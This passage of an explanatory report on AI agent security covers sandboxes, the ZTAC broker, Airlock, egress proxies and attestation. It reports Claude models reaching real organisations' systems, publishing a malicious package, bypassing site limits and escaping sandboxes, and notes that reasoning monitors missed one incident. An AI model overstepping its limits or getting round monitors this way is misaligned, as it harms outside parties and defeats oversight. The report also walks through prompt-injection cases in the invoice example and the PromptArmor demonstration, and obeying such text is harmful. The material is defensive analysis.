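- It covers shell commands only. Claude Code's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) stay outside it.
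- Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks access.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try to run it outside. Depending on the settings, a person, a second model or nobody reviews this.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it.

An administrator can use settings to turn on the sandbox, forbid retries outside it and prevent Claude Code from starting without it. To make it harder for a sandboxed command to widen its own access, Anthropic blocks it from writing to the files that hold Claude Code's settings and hooks, even when they are in the project's directory. In recent versions, a downloaded project's settings can't loosen a sandbox that an administrator has made mandatory.

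A sandbox also can't contain code that runs before it starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the separate sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of limits as the shell sandbox to everything Claude Code starts.

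OpenAI's Codex sandboxes commands by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says it uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and a native sandbox on Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work. Codex can edit files in the current workspace, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says network access is off unless the user enables it. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a stricter read-only profile and one called `:danger-full-access`, which removes the local restrictions. Codex's default is safer than Claude Code's, which matters because many people never change their settings.

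Anthropic uses stronger isolation for users who can't be expected to understand shell commands. Its desktop agent for office work, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared. This would suit Alice better than repeated questions about commands. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so it was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. The isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards.

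### Names and objects

Many security rules refer to files by name, but one file can have several names. A symbolic link, for example, is a small file that points to another. Suppose a rule forbids the accounts agent from changing `suppliers.csv`, and `notes.txt` is a link to that file. A check that only compares names would let the agent change the supplier list by writing to `notes.txt`. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) cites a case where six coding assistants wrote through a link in a project to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval windows showed only the name of the link.

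Commey traces many attacks on coding agents to this gap between the name a rule checks and the object the action affects. Approvals can have the same gap. For example, a person might allow the agent to read a harmless certificate through a link, and the agent might point the link at a password file before using the approval.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), makes each decision about the object itself. A request to read a file goes through these steps:

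1. The agent runs in a kernel sandbox called a cell. It can't open its own project's files, start programs or use the network, so it sends a signed request to a broker outside the cell.
2. The broker follows any links to the actual file and records its inode, the number that the file system uses to identify it.
3. The broker checks the actual file against the policy. It then allows the request, refuses it or asks a person, who is shown the real file's name.
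4. If the request is allowed, the broker opens the file one directory at a time, rejects any link it meets on the way, and checks that the inode is still the one it recorded.

If the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts the program in another sandbox built from the same rules. Each approval expires after ten minutes, can be used only once, and applies only to the object the person reviewed.

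Commey tested five designs against 74 scripted attacks, on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the agent completely:

| Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| No protection | 74 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 |
| ZTAC without the sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

The command sandbox in the third row is modelled on those in current coding agents. It failed so often partly because programs inside it could read any file and the agent process was not confined. The agent could also leave a file in the project that the developer's tools would later run outside the sandbox, and all eight attacks of this kind succeeded. Since Commey designed the attacks to exploit such gaps and didn't test the commercial products themselves, the table can't show how often real attacks on those products succeed.

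ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held another 14 for a person to review, so its result depends partly on that person's judgment. The two successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded. This supports Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access.

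ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. One of the failures was a software build that had to start other programs, which ZTAC forbids. Even a request that did nothing took 4 ms, mostly because the broker first saved a record to disk to prevent replays. Programs took 8.5 to 18.4 ms longer to run with ZTAC. These delays would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model, but the failed workflows would be a problem for many developers.

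Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC during development, seven of which were gaps between names and objects. All are fixed, but they show that the problem is hard to avoid even for someone looking for it. The prototype runs only on macOS, and a Linux version would need something besides Landlock to protect individual files inside an allowed directory. ZTAC also cannot detect harmful content in a file that the agent is supposed to edit. If the agent puts harmful code in a test, only a review of the change will reveal it before the developer runs the test.

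### Agents that look for flaws

Sandlock and ZTAC both assume that the kernel enforces its restrictions correctly. That is reasonable for a program with ordinary bugs, or for malicious code written without knowledge of the machine it would run on. It is less reasonable for a capable agent, which can study its surroundings, read the error messages and try something else. Anderson's malicious user could do this too, but a company may run thousands of agents overnight with nobody watching.

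Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have escaped both containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software bugs.

They conclude that existing sandboxes are no longer sufficient. In Anthropic's products, by contrast, the established tools (gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors) have been dependable, while a network proxy that Anthropic wrote failed. The two accounts are compatible, because a skilled agent needs only one weak point, and every deployment includes some configuration and new code that could contain one. For the accounts agent, the company can leave fewer weak points by converting each invoice in a fresh sandbox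 that contains no other files, credentials or network connection. The agent could still escape, but it would have much less to work with.

### Keeping the supervisor on a separate machine

Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for cases where an agent has already taken over its operating system. Agent harnesses commonly rely on a supervisor, a program that checks file and network requests, manages credentials and keeps a log. If the supervisor runs on the agent's machine, an agent that controls the kernel can switch off the checks, read the credentials and alter the log.

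Airlock therefore puts the agent and the supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. The host can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, but the processor and its firmware prevent this for confidential ones. Airlock uses Arm's version of the technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own, so it has to go through the supervisor's machine:

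1. When the agent opens a file or a connection, its machine places a request in memory that only the two virtual machines share. The firmware blocks the host from this memory and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with anyone else.
2. The supervisor's machine checks the request against the user's policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the supervisor's machine reads the file or opens the connection itself. It adds real credentials where needed, because the agent has only fake ones.
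4. It records the operation and returns the result.

An agent that takes over its machine's kernel can send any request, but the supervisor's machine still checks each one. A remote service can use attestation to verify which software is supervising the agent.

No commercial processor with CCA was available for the tests, so the researchers emulated CCA on a small development board. They ran twelve tasks six times each, with and without Airlock. Airlock increased the average time per task by about 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local work took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. Keeping a copy of the log in an outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds.

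Some operations slowed down much more. Large transfers between the two machines ran at less than half the speed of transfers within one machine, and small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took 2.5 times as long. The researchers expect lower overhead on real CCA hardware. Their experiments measured speed, and their claim that Airlock can contain a skilled agent rests on an analysis of the design.

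The company must still trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a full Linux kernel. That is far too much code to meet Anderson's requirement of complete testing, although the agent can reach it only through two narrow interfaces. Airlock doesn't protect against physical attacks or a host that stops the machines, and an agent working with a malicious host might still leak data through the timing of its actions. The supervisor will also forward the £4,200 payment to the thief if the policy lets the agent send payments to the bank.

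## Controlling the agent's network access

The accounts agent can convert an invoice without a network connection, but the rest of its job requires connections to the company's mail service, the supplier database, the bank and the language model, which usually runs on a vendor's computers. Data can leave through any of these connections. Egress control limits which outside destinations a program may contact and what it may send there.

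### Sending all traffic through a proxy

The usual method is to route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. The proxy runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can't edit the proxy's rules.

1. The company gives the sandbox no network route except a connection to the proxy. A firewall drops everything else.
2. When the agent needs the bank, its software asks the proxy to connect to the bank's hostname.
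3. The proxy establishes which agent is asking, either from the agent's certificate or from the private connection on which the request arrived.
4. The proxy looks for the hostname on that agent's allow list and refuses the request if it isn't there.
5. If the hostname is listed, the proxy either passes the encrypted traffic along or decrypts and inspects it, depending on the rule for that destination.
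6. The proxy records the request and the decision.

The firewall in step 1 is essential. Many programs can be set to use a proxy, but a program that ignores the setting will connect directly unless the firewall blocks it. The identity check in step 3 lets the company keep a separate list for each agent, so a research agent that browses the web can't also connect to the bank.

Some products use a block list instead, which permits every destination that isn't on it. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Claude Code sends a site's hostname to Anthropic before fetching a page, so that Anthropic can compare it with a list of blocked sites. In Saxton's small, informal tests in September 2026, Claude Code refused to fetch pages from Reddit and the BBC, among others. A block list suits an agent that has to browse widely, because nobody can list every useful site in advance.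 But a thief can get around it by registering a new domain that isn't on the list. The accounts agent needs only a few destinations, so its company can use an allow list.

### Name lookups and encrypted traffic

Computers connect to numerical addresses, so a program first has to look up the address for a domain name. It asks a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which may pass the question on to a server run by the name's owner. An agent in a sandbox that blocks connections but permits lookups can therefore still send small messages to an outsider in the names it looks up.

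The remedy is to let only the proxy look up names, and only after finding the name on the allow list. The proxy should also check the address returned. Whoever controls a name can point it at any address, including one inside the company's network, and the proxy may be able to reach machines that the agent can't. The proxy then has to connect to the address it checked, because a second lookup might return a different one.

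Encryption limits what the proxy can check. Almost all web traffic uses TLS, so a proxy that only passes it along can read the hostname and measure the amount of data, but can't read the page address, the form fields or an attached file. The agent's software supplies that hostname, and if one hosting company serves many sites from the same machines, the software could name one site and request another inside the encrypted connection.

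The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to inspect it. The company creates its own certificate authority and configures the sandbox to trust it. When the agent connects to a file-sharing service, for example, the proxy presents a certificate for that service signed by the company's authority. It decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it on to the service over a second encrypted connection. The proxy can apply rules to the type of request, the page address, the account in use and the contents.

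A proxy that inspects traffic handles passwords and payment details in readable form, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base for keeping them secret, and an intruder who takes it over can read all the traffic it inspects. Inspection also breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate, and it breaks mutual TLS, as does any gateway that ends the agent's encrypted connection. The company could reasonably pass traffic to the bank through without decrypting it, since the bank does its own checks, and inspect traffic to mail and file-sharing services, where the agent could send data to almost anyone.

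### Leaks through permitted services

Suppose the agent has a payment file listing 200 suppliers with their account numbers, and white text in an invoice tells it to send the file to a stranger. Whether the proxy stops this depends on the route:

| Request | Allow list of hostnames | Allow list with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the file to an unknown site | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload it to the thief's account at the company's file-sharing service | Allowed | Blocked if the proxy accepts only the company's account |
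| Email it to the thief through the company's mail service | Allowed | Blocked if the proxy accepts only registered recipients |
| Email it to a registered supplier who is in league with the thief | Allowed | Blocked only if the proxy recognises the contents |
| Pay the thief £4,200 through the bank | Allowed | Blocked only if the proxy also checks the payee |

Allowing an agent to connect to a hostname lets it reach a service that may have millions of customers, and someone trying to steal data may be one of them. The risk is greater if the allow list includes every name under a cloud provider's domain, because anyone can rent space there.

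Inspection helps most when the rule concerns something simple, such as which account is in use. Recognising what is being sent is much harder, because an agent can encode, encrypt or paraphrase it first. Both attacks that got past Commey's ZTAC sandbox disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted address. Size limits don't help much either. UK bank details consist of a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, so those of all 200 suppliers come to 2,800 digits, less than a short email. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop ordinary correspondence.

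Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send the private data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing. For example, an agent that reads hostile emails but has no access to private data cannot leak any.

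The outward channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by making any web request, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. A single tool can also combine all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders would see them. An allow list wouldn't have prevented a leak through this server, because the agent was supposed to use GitHub. Willison also reports a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a malicious web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and code and send them out through its browser. A proxy can control that route only if the browser's traffic also goes through the proxy.

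Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the outward channel, which supports intervening at egress. But he warns that vendors can't protect users who connect tools from several sources themselves, and advises those users to avoid the combination altogether. The accounts agent as a whole can't avoid it, because it has to read invoices from outsiders, use the suppliers' details and send email. The company can still separate these capabilities by letting one component read invoices without network access and another send messages from a fixed template to addresses in the supplier database.

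The three capabilities explain data theft, but the attacker who hides white text in an invoice is after money and doesn't need the agent to reveal anything. This attack needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can make payments. The rule about registered accounts does more to prevent it than any network control.

### Dividing the network

Egress control can also apply inside a company. Segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule permits it. The rules might let the accounts agent's zone connect to the proxy and the supplier database but not to payroll. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't reach the payroll system to log in or exploit its flaws.

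Traditional company networks checked traffic at the outer edge and largely trusted whatever was inside. An agent on Alice's office computer would benefit from that trust, and so would anyone who could manipulate the agent. Zero-trust networking removes that trust by requiring the supplier database to authenticate and authorize each request, even one from a machine on the same network. The workload certificates that identify agents make this practical.

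Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, in which Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services. A service that many network zones can reach may give an attacker a path from one to another.

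Neither measure shows whether a permitted message is appropriate. For example, if the agent emails a genuine supplier about invoice 1182 but attaches the whole payment file, the zone, certificate and destination are all still correct.

### A network check that takes account of context

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) address this kind of oversharing in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, a proposal from the University of Chicago. They argue that connectivity rules can keep an agent away from unapproved destinations but can't stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. Instructions in the prompt can take context into account, but they leave enforcement to the agent the company is trying to restrain.

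The design builds on older work on computer networks. In SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007), a central server decided which machines could communicate, and simple switches enforced its decisions. Tran and colleagues put a similar central service, the control plane, out of the agents' reach. They pair each agent with a sidecar, a program that intercepts all the agent's external actions, including tool calls, file access and messages to other agents.

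1. The company writes its policies in the control plane, which distributes them to the sidecars.
2. An agent attempts an action, and its sidecar holds the request.
3. A classifier in the sidecar decides what kind of check the request needs, based on the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk.
4. A rules engine handles clear cases, such as a forbidden destination. Cases that depend on purpose go to a semantic engine, which considers the user's intent, the current task and recent actions.
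5. The sidecar allows the request, removes part of it, refuses it or asks the user. It also records the decision.

The agent has no network access by default. A trusted authority must issue it a capability before it can send data anywhere, and the capability specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The accounts agent might have one for sending a supplier questions about that supplier's own invoices. The sidecar could then let through the email about invoice 1182 but remove the payment file.

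The semantic policies draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its context. Medical details are appropriate in a message to a health service, but not in one to a restaurant-booking service. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into a function that software runs on every message, with the sender, recipient, task and data labels as inputs. In effect, this would enforce the label rules of FIDES and CaMeL at the network.

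The paper reports no experiments and gives no figures for how many leaks the design would stop, how many legitimate messages it would block or how long the checks would take. The semantic engine most needs testing. Tran and colleagues criticise defences that depend on a language model's judgment, yet their control plane distributes a list of approved models for semantic evaluation. A separate model is harder for an attacker to reach than the agent's own, but it can still be wrong. They acknowledge that an attacker might get a forbidden message approved by manipulating the context the agent supplies. The classifier is another weak point, because a risky request it treats as routine never gets the closer check.

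The design also gives the company no control over data once an outside service has received it. Filtering what comes in would be harder than filtering what goes out, because a hostile sender can supply false labels or avoid any channel that the sidecar can inspect. Agents often start other agents or connect to new tools partway through a task, and rules written in advance may not cover these changes. If the sidecar shares a machine with the agent, it needs the same protection from the agent as any other supervisor.

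### Test environments that were open to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a network boundary that nobody had properly checked. Anthropic was testing how well Claude models could attack computers, using capture-the-flag exercises in which each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The boundary was meant to keep the models in a closed network, where an attack could only affect machines built for the exercise.

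An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environments had live internet access, although Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they had none. Three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

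Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a different failure, in which its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Stronger isolation is the remedy for that kind of escape. The Claude models already had an open path to the internet, so stronger isolation software would not have helped unless someone also closed that path. According to Anthropic, checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring them in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

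In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now believes the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers edited Mythos 5's record of the incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

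Newer models did better, but they still need a network boundary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that simulations may not predict real behaviour. It also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A firewall restricts traffic regardless of whether the model or the monitor believes the environment is real, and Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

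Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- The test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the environment.
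- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation begins.
- Before the tests, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access.
- The prompt gives boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor with a description of the permitted scope watches the run. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

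For its own tests, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks a tool call when a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. A search of recent internal evaluations found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to outside systems being compromised.

Alice's company can easily copy the most basic of these practices. Before each batch of invoices, a test program in the agent's sandbox could try to reach an unlisted site, look up an outside domain name and connect directly to an IP address. The agent would start only if all three attempts failed.

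### Unwanted actions on live websites

An agent whose task requires the web can't work behind a closed network boundary. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

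An allow list of hostnames would have stopped such actions only on unlisted sites. A proxy that inspects traffic can also permit requests that read a page and refuse those that submit a form. This separation is incomplete because some badly designed sites change data in response to a read request, and a page address can itself carry data out. The proxy has to check every redirect, since a shortened link names one site and leads to another.

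*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a blunter measure and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026). This is practical for a test, which can often use copies of websites, but a company whose agent has to pay real invoices can't disconnect it from the bank.

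### How websites can recognise agents

Website operators may also want to limit agents, but first they have to recognise them. Most rely on the User-Agent header, a line in each request that names the software, or on lists of network addresses. Anyone can copy a User-Agent header, and many customers of a cloud provider may share its addresses.

An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a standard for signed requests. In Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the process has four steps:

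1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address in a header called Signature-Agent. The signature covers at least the name of the site or the full address requested.
3. The website fetches the keys, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to allow, limit or block the request.

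The web address serves as the agent's identifier, so sites can still recognize the provider after it replaces its keys. The signature travels with the request, as a workload proof token does, so it isn't lost when a proxy decrypts the traffic. The site and the provider don't need a prior agreement, which would be impractical for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't identify the operator, rule out malicious intent or establish that the agent is allowed to do what it asks. The protocol doesn't identify Alice or cover delegation, so the bank would still need an access token before it paid anyone. A dishonest operator can abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise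 their agents.

The working group's first version is a draft dated 1 September 2026. It will expire on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it.

Honest agents may gain little from being recognised. When Saxton requested a CNN page, the site refused the request labelled as Claude's but returned a normal page for an ordinary request. If sites treat signed requests the same way, operators will have a reason to leave their agents' requests unsigned.

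## Proving remotely what software is running

A signed web request shows which provider an agent comes from, but not what software made the request. If Alice's company rents the accounts agent from a vendor that runs it on its own server, the bank has only the vendor's word that the harness still checks account numbers. The bank can't inspect the server or trust the software's own report, because altered software can report that it is the approved version. Attestation instead relies on a chip that the vendor can't reprogram, which signs evidence of what the machine has loaded.

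### From measurement to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties involved in remote attestation. One of its examples is a bank that refuses to deal with a system unless the bank knows the system is in a good state.

| Role | In the invoice example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The vendor's server | Signed measurements, called evidence |
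| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer | Vouches for the chip and its signing key |
| Reference value provider | An auditor who reviewed the agent | The measurements of approved versions |
| Verifier | A checking service at the bank | Compares the evidence with the approved values |
| Relying party | The bank's payment service | Decides whether to accept payments |

When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, and the kernel hashes the harness. Each layer does this before starting the next, so an altered harness can't stop the kernel from recording its hash.

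The chip keeps the result in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only add a measurement m, and the chip then calculates a new value from the old one:

R(new) = H(R(old), m)

If the register starts at zero, the bootloader b, kernel k and harness h give:

R = H(H(H(0, b), k), h)

Only the same measurements in the same order produce this value. A program that runs later can add to the register but can't return it to an earlier value without restarting the machine, which also restarts the measuring. No earlier layer measures the code in read-only memory, so the bank has to trust the manufacturer for that code. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a TPM, a common security chip, doesn't collect measurements itself. Other software has to send it the measurements, and the bank must trust that software as well.

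The bank can then accept payments only from an approved version of the agent:

1. An auditor reviews version 3.2, builds it and calculates the register value it should produce. The bank adds the value to its approved list.
2. The vendor's server starts version 3.2, and each layer measures the next.
3. The agent's software generates a new key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and contacts the bank.
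4. The bank's verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the register value, the nonce and a hash of the agent's public key.
6. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it just sent and that the register value is on the list.
7. For a limited time, the payment service accepts requests signed with the agent's private key. After that, the agent has to attest again.

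In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) describes the same three checks as in step 6. If the vendor removes the account check, the harness's hash changes, so the register value is no longer on the list. If the vendor replays an old report, the nonce is wrong. Copying a genuine report to another server also fails, because that server lacks the private key.

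Tying a report to a network connection has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, in which a client verifies a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The protocol establishes which software is running, but not where it is running. The flaw affects systems in use, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

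A measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If an intruder exploits a bug in the harness an hour later, the register still holds the approved value. Once someone discovers the bug, the bank can remove version 3.2 from its list to force the vendor to update. Harmless updates change the value too, so a vendor that releases a new version every week needs each one audited.

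### Protected areas inside a computer

Measuring the harness achieves little if the vendor's administrator can alter it in memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by isolating an area of the machine from the operating system and the administrator. The processor encrypts the area's memory, and attestation shows what software it started with.

TEEs differ in how much software they protect. Intel's SGX can protect a single process, which keeps the trusted computing base small, but early versions had too little memory for most language models. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. An agent can run there with few changes, but the bank also has to trust the virtual machine's operating system. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves also protect virtual machines, but they depend on Amazon's hypervisor to measure and isolate the code, so anyone who relies on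 them has to trust Amazon.

Large models need a graphics processor (GPU), and some Nvidia GPUs, such as the H100, have a confidential mode that works with a TEE on the main processor. The verifier then needs evidence from both chips and some assurance that they are in the same computer.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured what it costs to run a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in a Nitro Enclave without a GPU:

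| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no TEE | 202.00 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Its cost per token was 2.2 times that of the same number of ordinary cores, because the enclave required a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU and ran 110 times slower, mostly because it had no GPU. These figures understate the gap, because the enclave ran a compressed version of the model while the GPU ran a more precise one. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't test one.

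These figures rule out this kind of enclave for an agent that uses a large model. A TEE is much more practical for the harness, which does little computation and spends most of its time waiting for the model.

### What a measurement can cover

| Part of the agent | What a matching hash establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The approved checks are in the code | Whether the code has bugs |
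| System prompt | The instructions are the approved ones | Whether the model follows them |
| Tool code | The tools on the server are unchanged | What tools on other companies' servers do |
| Model weights | The model is the reviewed one | How it responds to new text |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) presents a system that lets one organisation check the model, tools and system prompt of another organisation's agent. The agent's own organisation writes the approved versions into its identity token, and each request must include a report of what the agent is currently running. In simulations with five models, an attacker who replaced the agent's model always succeeded without this check. When an attacker replaced the system prompt, the model refused to comply only 27% of the time. With the check, both attacks always failed.

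ATI reads the configuration and compares it within the same program, with no signed evidence from hardware. The experiment therefore shows that comparing configurations catches substitutions, but does not show that this would work against a dishonest operator. ATI also checks a request only when it first enters the simulated group of organisations, so it does not check agents that receive the task later.

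The model is the hardest part to measure because it often runs on another company's computers. The vendor's server can prove that its harness connects to the model company's genuine service and sends it the approved prompt, but it can't prove which model produced the reply or whether the model company added instructions. The bank has to trust the model company on both points unless that company runs the model in a TEE and provides its own attestation. Bicakci reports that Microsoft offers a service of this kind on Azure, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and the system prompt.

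Attestation can also cover the model's input. Bicakci proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications, where an applicant might hide white text asking for a high score. The agency hashes the original file, removes invisible text, and hashes the cleaned version that the model will read. A signed record links both hashes to the model, the scoring rules and the result. A similar record for the £4,200 invoice would show whether the supplier's file had changed and which version the model received. The cleaning could still miss a hidden instruction.

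### Proving that a safety check ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply attestation to the vendor's promise. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's tool calls or replies. Their system lets a developer prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran, while keeping the rest of the agent secret:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which measures it.
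2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The TEE doesn't measure this part.
3. The wrapper runs the agent on an input x and produces a response r.
4. The TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with H(x, r), a hash of the input and the response.
5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and checks it, the signature and the hash.

The researchers built this with Nitro Enclaves and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code ten times, and altered the signed report and the response a hundred times each. The user's check detected every change.

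Running in the TEE made replies and guardrail checks take 25% to 38% longer. Producing a signed report added about 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. The server cost 18.5 times as much ($0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104), but roughly $140 a month is still a small price for an agent that handles supplier payments.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can still test harmful replies against it in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. This would often take little effort, since Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content.

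The developer could also attack the wrapper from inside the TEE. If the private agent can run commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text prompts, not code. This is safer, but it excludes any agent whose private part includes custom tools.

For the accounts agent, the rule about registered accounts would be a better guardrail than a model that looks for unsafe text. But the rule needs a list of accounts, and a dishonest vendor could supply a list that includes the thief's account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that trusted hardware can show that a program fetched data from a particular source, but not that the data is correct. The wrapper should therefore fetch the list directly from Alice's company, over a connection that the vendor can't redirect.

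### Tying private code to an audit

Proof-of-Guardrail requires a guardrail that anyone can read, but a vendor may want to keep its harness secret, and a model company almost certainly won't publish its best model's weights. An auditor may have secrets too, since a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for parties that don't trust each other:

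1. A TEE starts from a public software image, generates a key pair and attests to both the image and the public key.
2. The model company and the auditor check this evidence. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data.
3. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, and runs the tests in a sandbox so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements.
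4. It publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the result.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The same method works for the vendor's private harness. An auditor examines the code in confidence and publishes its hash with the findings. The bank can then require the vendor's server to attest to that hash, without seeing the code itself. If the vendor later removes the account check or deploys the wrong version by mistake, the hash will no longer match the audited one, and the bank will notice.

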